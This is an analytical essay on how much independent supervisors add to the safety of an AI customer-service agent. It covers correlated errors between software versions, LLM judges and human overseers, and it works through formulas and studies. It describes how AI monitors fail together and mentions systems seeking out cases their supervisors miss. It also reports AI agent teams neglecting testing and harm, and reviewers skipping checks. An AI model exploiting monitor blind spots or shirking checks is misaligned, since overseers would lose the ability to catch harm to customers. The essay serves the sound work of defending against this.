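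The argument is weaker when harm is irreversible, because a repair protects only later customers. The company can't take back a home address once a violent former partner has seen it. Hidden failures weaken the evidence even more, because the company records each unnoticed leak as a request handled safely. The system then looks safer than it is, and the company may expand its use as a result.

Failures that affect every copy at once remove the advantage of starting small. A thousand cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same moment, which a thousand human drivers rarely do. Bishop and colleagues' formula doesn't cover such failures because it treats mishaps on different demands as independent. If the agent exposes every customer's records in a situation that arises about once in ten years, that situation has less than a 2% chance of arising during a 60-day first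 stage. By the time it does arise, the company will probably have released the agent to everyone.

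## Working out what a second supervisor adds

The company can also have a supervisor check the agent's replies before customers see them. Suppose the agent leaks data on one in 10,000 requests and the supervisor misses one leak in 100. If the supervisor is no worse at catching this agent's leaks than other leaks, a leak reaches a customer on one request in a million. A second supervisor that also misses one leak in 100, independently of the first, would reduce this to one in 100 million.

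Each of these figures can be tested with relatively few trials. For 95% confidence, the agent has to handle about 30,000 requests without a leak, and each supervisor has to catch about 300 planted leaks in a row. Testing the whole arrangement for one leak in 100 million would take 300 million requests. A second supervisor also causes more false alarms. If each supervisor wrongly blocks one in 1,000 harmless replies and either can block a reply alone, customers lose up to 2,000 good replies a day.

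Checking work twice is a much older idea than AI. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, mention that Charles Babbage recommended using two computers, meaning two people. Software engineers later developed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. Airbus has used different versions of software in its flight controls. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

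Writing several versions of a program used to be very expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made it much cheaper and that people are experimenting with it again. Research on N-version programming is also useful for judging supervisors, because it deals with how often two checkers fail on the same case.

### Three versions and a vote

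Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a control program that run once a second and vote. The system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same run. Each version fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, a given pair fails together once in 10¹² runs. There are three pairs, so the system fails about three times in 10¹² runs. At 3,600 runs an hour, the chance of a system failure is 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one in a hundred million.

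Without assuming that the versions fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate that the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. It is zero if no two versions ever fail on the same run. Their upper figure is the chance that at least one of the three versions fails during the hour. That is too high for a majority vote, which fails only if at least two versions fail, so the true maximum is half as large, or about one in 185. This is still 500,000 times the figure for independent failures, even though each version is just as reliable.

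### The formula for joint error

To find out where in this range a pair of checkers lies, an assessor needs to know how strongly their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers that judge the same cases:

*P*(both err) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the error correlation. The square roots are the standard deviations of the checkers' errors when an error counts as 1 and a correct judgement as 0. If *ρ* is zero, only the product *p*₁*p*₂ remains.

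The joint error rate is at most the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂, because two checkers can't both err more often than the better one does. It is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the joint rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent but could be as high as 5%.

If two checkers each err in 1% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, a value that Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models from different families, the first term is 0.01% and the second is 0.26 × 0.99%, or about 0.257%. Both checkers therefore err in about 0.27% of cases, about 27 times the rate for independent checkers. The second checker catches 73% of the first one's errors instead of 99%.

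The correlation matters more as the checkers improve:

| Error rate of each checker | Both err, correlation 0 | Both err, correlation 0.01 | Both err, correlation 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 | one in 100 | one in 92 | one in 30 |
| One in 100 | one in 10,000 | one in 5,000 | one in 370 |
| One in 1,000 | one in a million | one in 91,000 | one in 3,800 |

If the two checkers' errors are independent, cutting each checker's error rate tenfold cuts the rate of joint errors a hundredfold. With a correlation of 0.26, the same improvement cuts the joint rate only about tenfold once errors are rare, because the joint rate is then close to *ρ* times the error rate of either checker. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint errors in the last row eleven times as common as they would be with independent errors. The table holds the correlation fixed to show this effect, but in practice a correlation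 measured on common errors may not apply to rare ones.

A less correlated checker isn't always better. Suppose the company replaces its second checker with one whose correlation with the first is 0.10, but which errs in 5% of cases instead of 1%. The joint error rate stays at 0.27%, because the extra errors cancel the benefit of the lower correlation.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs written by teams who never spoke to each other don't necessarily fail independently, though people once hoped they would. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, using the example of two similar coins. Under one condition, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. If the coins were independent, both would land tails on 25% of tosses.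 They actually do so on 26% (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6²), because the condition affects both coins even though neither coin affects the other.

For programs, the condition is the input. Eckhardt and Lee imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and define the difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), as the share of those programs that fail on it. If two teams work separately, each is in effect drawing a program at random from this collection. The chance that both programs fail on *x* is then θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in real use gives

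*P*(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is how often two separately written programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. The programs are therefore expected to fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally difficult.

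Suppose two programs each have a 10% chance of failing on the same 1% of inputs and never fail on the rest. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. Each program fails on one input in 1,000 overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on only one in a million, a hundred times less often. The joint rate is higher because when the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard 1%, where the second program's chance of failing is 10% instead of its average 0.1%.

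The same reasoning applies to an agent and its supervisor. If the leaks the agent fails to prevent are mostly hard to recognise, such as a stranger's address deep inside a forwarded email, the supervisor will miss a larger share of them than it missed of the planted leaks.

Adding more versions also helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. Nobody had measured how difficulty varies in real programs, so Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible pattern in which a single version fails on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 under independence. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, when five would have been enough with independent failures.

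Adding more programs to a majority vote makes failure more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of all possible programs fail on an input, a single program has a 40% chance of getting it right, a majority vote of five has a 32% chance, and a majority vote of 21 has a 17% chance.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team works in the same way. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, the chance that a program from method A and one from method B both fail is

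*P*(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and then the pair does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

In the example above, suppose method B also has trouble with 1% of inputs, but a different 1%. The two programs then never fail together. If one in ten of A's hard inputs is also hard for B, they fail together on one input in 100,000. That is ten times the rate for independent failures, but a tenth of the rate for two programs written by the same method. The customer-service company might apply this by pairing its agent with an ordinary program that compares every address in a reply with the customer's own record. This program would miss leaks in unusual wording, but a customer's story about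 why they need a neighbour's address would have no effect on it.

It is hard to show that two methods really differ in this way. Estimating the covariance takes many programs written with each method, and a company building one system has only one of each. When Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from experimental data, it was positive in one case and negative in another, but the negative case was rather contrived. Littlewood and colleagues see no way, at present, to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

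They still recommend different methods when the methods are equally good and either program alone can bring the system to safety. Even if the correlation is positive, the pair should on average fail together less often than two programs written by one method. The advice doesn't always hold when three versions take a majority vote, because it is possible to construct cases in which different methods make the system less reliable. A very different method can also be a poor choice if its programs fail much more often.

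### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a version of the same program without discussing it with the others. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

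Six of the versions never failed, and the average failure rate was about seven in 10,000. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. Their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such cases if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed on each of two inputs. The test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

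Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. That oversight made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The shared faults appeared in versions from both universities, so a common teacher can't be the cause. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the same mistakes as others.

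Using several versions still helped. On average, a majority vote among three versions failed on about four inputs in 100,000, roughly 18 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million. Some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions, so a developer with three particular programs can't assume that voting among them will bring the average benefit.

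### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They objected that the program was small, that "classroom programmers" had written it using a "casual programming process", and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also pointed to a later experiment at their university, in which six teams produced very few identical faults, and concluded that a more disciplined process would make independence possible.

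Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that the later experiment hadn't tested independence or reported failure rates. Counting identical faults can't replace such a test, because different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input, as Knight and Leveson had seen in their own versions. They added that the earlier Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates had produced much less reliable programs than theirs, although one of these comparisons may be unfair because the test inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

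They also argued that the Los Angeles specification, which ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, had reduced the variety between versions. Their own specification was six pages long and stated only what the program had to do. Programs of about 550 and 1,300 lines are both tiny by industrial standards.

The strongest part of the reply is a replication led by NASA at four universities. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports the results for 20 versions of a program and 921,000 inputs. The researchers, who included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Voting among three versions again helped, cutting the average failure rate from six in 1,000 to two in 10,000.

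The critics were right that an experiment with students writing short programs can't show how large the effect is in industry, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the program they studied. But a developer who wants to multiply two failure rates still has to give a reason for believing that the failures are independent. The suggestion that a better process would make them independent was only a conjecture.

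### Why tests cannot settle the matter

Testing directly for independence can mislead the developer. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the system would fail about three times in ten billion hours, but in the example two versions fail together once in ten million hours. The developer could test the system for 100 years and still have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. A developer who then concluded that the versions were independent would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

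The rate of joint failures adds directly to the system's failure rate, without being multiplied by another small number. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, a developer therefore has to show that joint failures are at least that rare, which takes as long as testing a single system for the same claim. Experiments can reveal dependence when failures are fairly common, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can't confirm independence at very low failure rates, where developers most want to rely on it.

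The customer-service company has the same problem. To show that the supervisor misses no more than one in 100 of the agent's real leaks, the company needs about 300 real leaks, all of them caught. If the agent leaks on one in 10,000 requests, collecting 300 leaks takes three million requests. Testing the agent and supervisor together for a rate of one leak in a million would take the same number, so testing them separately saves no requests. Planted leaks are much faster to collect but, as with the grader, they may be easier to catch than real ones.

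### A second channel that may be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which an assessor may multiply two small numbers without assuming that failures are independent. Their system has two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B, which they call "possibly perfect", is so simple that it may contain no faults, in which case it will never fail.

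Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and *p*_B the probability that B contains any fault that could make it fail. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

*P*(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

The multiplication is valid because *p*_B describes channel B as a whole, not its behaviour on a particular demand. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a failure of A is a sign that the input is hard, which makes B more likely to fail too. Here, a hard input can't change whether B contains a fault. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, compare this to drawing balls from two urns, one holding all the demands and the other holding all the programs that B's developers might have written. The ball drawn from one urn doesn't affect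 the ball drawn from the other.

The idea came from assessing the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. Assessors required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is much simpler and doesn't depend on software. If an assessor were 99% sure that the secondary system had no design fault, the two together would fail on at most one demand in 100,000.

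For the customer-service agent, the second channel could be the database rule that limits which records it can fetch. Suppose the agent tries to fetch someone else's record on one in 10,000 requests, and the engineers are 99% sure that the rule has no fault. The chance of a leak on a given request is then at most one in a million. If the agent handles a million requests a day, there is a 99% chance that the rule never lets someone else's record through, and a 1% chance that it has a fault that could cause up to 100 leaks a day. The company therefore shouldn't expect a steady one leak a day.

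In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood apply the same reasoning to computers that must finish calculations on time. The complex channel does everything, and engineers estimate its running times by measurement. The simple channel contains only the critical calculations, and engineers analyse its code and hardware to work out the longest time each could take. If that analysis is right, the simple channel never misses a deadline. But if the deadline is too late to keep an aircraft stable, the aircraft can be in danger even when both channels meet it.

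Such mistakes in the requirements affect both channels, so an assessor has to allow for them separately. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for the probability of a fault common to both channels, which makes the limit approximately *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B. A support note filed under the wrong customer's name is such a fault, since the customer-service agent would quote it and the database rule would release it. Littlewood and Rushby think *C* could plausibly be as low as one in ten million, but suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious choice. For the customer-service agent, the lower value gives a limit of about one leak in 910,000 requests, and the cautious one gives about one in 91,000. With the cautious value, even a perfect database rule couldn't support the company's one-in-a-million claim.

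The number for *p*_B is also hard to justify. A mathematical proof can show that the rule matches its specification, but not that the specification covers every kind of leak. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in the worst case, no number of failure-free tests makes an assessor more confident that a program is perfect, because a program with an extremely rare fault would pass them too.

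They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure rate below a very small number ε. If *p*_B is now the probability that B falls short of this standard, the limit becomes ε(1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B, before any allowance for common faults. With ε at one in ten million and the other figures unchanged, the company could claim at most one leak in about 910,000 requests, slightly worse than with perfection. But it can now use tests to support its belief in the rule. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in ten million takes 30 million queries without a failure, and a program can send those to the database without running the language model.

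## Whether AI supervisors make the same mistakes

The company will probably use a language model as its supervisor, because no fixed program can judge every kind of reply. The customer-service agent is also a language model, and developers train such models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the agent and supervisor may make mistakes on the same requests. Several groups have measured how much different models' errors overlap, mostly using benchmark questions with known answers.

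### Giving the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford University. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, where every question has three wrong options, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guesses. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

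Related models matched more often. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer added about seven percentage points, and sharing a base architecture (the underlying network design) added about eight. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they were unrelated. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they matched about five points more often on the Hugging Face questions and 13 points more often on HELM. Two highly accurate models from different companies may therefore still make the same mistakes.

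This measure matters most when a model grades answers by comparing them with what it would have answered itself, because it then marks a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. The measure is of little use for a supervisor that only decides whether a reply contains a leak, because two checkers that are both wrong about a reply must have given the same verdict. For these supervisors, the relevant measure is how often both are wrong.

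Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

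Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 other models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a much larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks were still correlated, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

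They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. Harder questions increased the overlap only slightly, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Both studies date from the first half of 2025 and cover models that are now old. If the trend has continued, current models' mistakes overlap more than those of the models studied.

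### Two models accepting one false claim

Gorbett and colleagues studied a task closer to a supervisor's. They gave 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, the same true and false claims from five datasets, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. They call this false agreement, and a company that investigates only when two supervisors disagree would miss it.

To compare model families, the researchers read the models' verdicts with probes. These are simple classifiers that sort claims into true and false using a model's internal activity. A mass-mean probe compares the average activity on true claims with the average on false ones, while a logistic probe uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

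| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation for both kinds of probe but hardly changed false agreement. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the two models.

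The joint error formula explains why the lower correlation helped so little. These readers wrongly accepted roughly 20% of the false claims, and two independent readers with that error rate would both accept 4% of them, which a lower correlation can't reduce. Correlation matters more for much better supervisors. In the earlier example of two supervisors that each miss 1% of leaks, raising the correlation from 0.26 to 0.36 raises the joint miss rate from 0.27% to 0.37%. But halving the second supervisor's error rate while staying in the same family would bring the joint miss rate down to 0.26%, if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

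Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether reading a model's internal activity gives a more independent check than asking it for an answer. With both methods set to accept the same share of claims, false agreement fell from 13.3% with written answers to 9.1% with mass-mean probes, which read the internal activity. Nearly all of the drop came from better accuracy. The part expected from independent errors fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percentage points, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because only they had labelled examples to learn from.

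### Catching shared errors without an answer key

In real use, nobody knows which of the accepted claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues get around this by pairing each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim might be that 61 is less than 72, and its opposite that 61 is the greater of the two. A model judges each claim separately. If it accepts both, we know without an answer key that it is wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same error. Their rate of false agreement is therefore at least as high as the rate at which this happens.

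Suppose two supervisors judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check proves a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other four, at least one supervisor accepts only the false claim. If both do, their verdicts look the same as those of two supervisors who both accept only the true claim. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no check of the verdicts alone can distinguish these two cases without further assumptions.

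The check's results depend on the models. Many models answer yes too readily, so they often contradict themselves. After a correction for this bias, the check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. With probes, it found 5% to 77%. The supervisors a company would most like to use are the most consistent ones, and the check finds the least in them because they rarely contradict themselves.

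The customer-service company could ask its supervisors whether the address in a reply belongs to the logged-in customer, and separately whether it belongs to someone else. It would have to leave out replies without an address and addresses that two customers share, because in those cases the two claims aren't opposites. A result of zero wouldn't show that the supervisors are independent, but a high result would be a good reason to replace one of them.

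### How nine judges become two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked how much information a panel of models provides. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's label as correct.

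The effective number of votes comes from the formula for the effective number of tests, with *k* judges in place of the variants of one template and *φ* as the average correlation between their errors:

*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 9/4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/*φ*, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 votes. Halving the correlation would raise the figure for nine judges to about 3.5.

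| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Nine judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94% accuracy on the main set. Apart from one unstable method, more sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gaps between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Keeping only the best judge from each model family reduced the effective number of independent judges to 1.93. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

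The sentence pairs came from a collection that researchers built to study human disagreement, so many of them have no clear answer. This makes the error rates unusually high, but it doesn't explain the correlation. On pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth four to six votes, but this treats people as interchangeable and so ignores habits that particular people share.

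The nine judges were all wrong together less often than "two votes" might suggest. Each judge was wrong on about 32% of the main set, so two independent judges would both be wrong on about 10%, but all nine were wrong on only 5.1%. A majority vote gained almost nothing from the extra judges, but a rule that lets any one judge stop a reply could gain a lot. It would cause more false alarms, but if each error were a missed leak, the panel would miss only 5.1%, compared with about 32% for a single judge.

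### When the whole group fails

Correlations between pairs of supervisors don't determine how often all of them miss the same leak. Suppose three supervisors check 100 planted leaks, each misses two, and each pair has one missed leak in common. Each pair may have missed a different leak, which the third supervisor caught, so no leak gets through. Or all three may have missed the same leak, and each missed one other leak alone, so one leak in 100 gets through. The individual error rates and the correlations between pairs are the same in both cases.

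Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were all wrong on the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and some of the 17 could be errors in the answer key, which would make every good model look wrong. But Chen found the same pattern on programming problems, where tests decide whether a solution works.

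At least one model answered each of 79 graduate-level science questions correctly when the questions were multiple-choice. When Chen removed the options and asked the models to write an answer, there were ten that every model got wrong. With enough models and only a few options, some model will pick the right one by luck, so a multiple-choice benchmark can hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share.

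None of these studies establishes why models fail together. Kim and colleagues' results for developers and architectures suggest that shared components and training contribute. Shared hard cases must also contribute, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, but Kohli's and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that these are often not the cases people find hard. A company therefore can't list them by asking its staff which requests look difficult.

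### Agents that leave the checking to others

A supervisor's error rate may also change when it works with others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All agents in a team used the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides from hospital records which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

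Teams of agents made worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, programs written by teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only one and five points for the two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither tests of a single agent nor a team's result on the other task would have predicted these results.

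Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Among runs that were alike in whether agents tested the program, noticed harm and fixed it, the difference was only four points.

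That is good evidence, with some weaknesses. Another Claude model read the transcripts to record these behaviours, and it knew how each run had ended, although it had to quote evidence for every finding. The behaviours also explained the gap much less well on the news task, where they explained it consistently only for Opus 4.7.

Neither adding reviewers nor adding a group chat reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and able to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. The specification alone had a modest effect, apparently by making agents more cautious, since they tested no more often than before.

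Error rates that the customer-service company measures for the agent and supervisor separately may therefore understate their error rates when they work together. An agent might check addresses less carefully if its instructions mention a supervisor, and a supervisor might be more lenient if its instructions mention another supervisor after it. Srinivasan and colleagues studied programming and consulting teams, so their findings may not apply here, but the company can test the effect on the agent by measuring its leak rate with and without any mention of the supervisor.

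### People who come to rely on AI

A person's mistakes are likely to differ from a model's, which is a reason to use people as supervisors. But people who watch a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, which is called automation bias.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent and had to approve or refuse its commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

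The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands. The published counts show that these people caught six of them, so adding people to the check would have reduced the misses only to 110. If their errors had been independent of the machine's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. The error correlation works out at only about 0.09, far lower than between the language models above, but a supervisor that misses 86% of dangerous commands is of little use even if its mistakes are different.

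Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers had no stake in the code they were protecting. In ordinary use, its customers approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Perhaps people pay more attention to decisions that are rare and easy to judge, though they may also just disagree with plans more often.

Experts are affected too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Radiologists often repeated errors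 they would have caught alone. Training may not be enough to prevent this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed advice from ChatGPT still scored significantly lower on diagnosis than those who received sound advice.

People are much better at catching mistakes when something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a programming agent that sometimes made mistakes. The participants readily found faults that made the automatic checks fail, but often missed faults that passed the checks, while feeling confident that they had looked carefully. A leaked address in a polite and fluent reply is the kind of fault they often missed.

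### Making the checks differ

The most promising way to make a supervisor's errors differ from the agent's is to give it evidence that the agent didn't use. If both read the same misleading email, both may conclude that a customer is entitled to a neighbour's address. A supervisor that also looks up the customer's record can see that the address isn't in it.

An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much such a look-up can matter. Reviewers, apparently language models, checked drafts for wrong figures. When their instructions put the share of faulty drafts at 3% instead of the true 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When the instructions gave the true rate, they looked something up in every review and no wrong figure got through. Throughout the experiment, whenever reviewers looked up a line that exposed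 the error, they corrected it. The company could therefore require the look-up on every reply instead of leaving it to the supervisor's judgement.

Supervisors can easily mistake a second look at old evidence for new evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers who supervise programming agents treat passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. If the agent relied on the same tests, a gap in them misleads both the agent and its supervisor.

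A different method can also help, such as the simple program that compares addresses with the customer's record. The program can catch only the leaks its rules describe, so it works best alongside a language model that looks for the rest.

Using another company's language model is a weaker version of the same idea. Chen compared groups of three models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best model in each group, and the mixed groups' accuracy was about 2.7 percentage points higher. But when the models differed in quality, a majority vote among three was on average less accurate than the best of the three, and ten points less accurate on the harder questions, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

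People contribute most if they form their own view before they see the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced their reliance on AI advice. Models can also direct people's attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with errors planted in three. Some also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT usually is and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored significantly higher than those who saw the advice alone, though the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the reminder. The other models evidently didn't share all of the planted errors, but errors that a language model makes on its own may be harder for other language models to detect.

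Whatever combination of supervisors the company chooses, it should count the leaks that all of them miss instead of multiplying their separate error rates. If it plants 3,000 independent leaks and at least one supervisor catches each, the rule of three puts the joint miss rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, however correlated the supervisors' errors are. This bound applies only to accidental leaks that resemble the planted ones, because an average rate gives no bound when a system seeks out the cases its supervisors miss.

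## Adding evidence that does not come from counting failures

If the company's engineers are 90% sure that the agent leaks on fewer than one in 100 million requests, they can support the one-in-a-million claim with a quarter of the usual number of tests. For much rarer failures, almost all the confidence has to come from prior beliefs like this one, because nobody can run enough tests. An assessor therefore has to ask what evidence could justify being 90% sure about a system that has hardly been used.

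### A developer's track record

One reason to trust a new system is that its developer's earlier systems turned out well. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much this is worth. Suppose each system that a team builds has the same unknown chance of meeting its reliability target, and an assessor starts by treating every value of that chance as equally plausible. After *n* successes in *n* independent attempts, the probability that the next system also succeeds is

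(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Ten successes give about 92%. It takes 18 to reach 95% and 98 to reach 99%.

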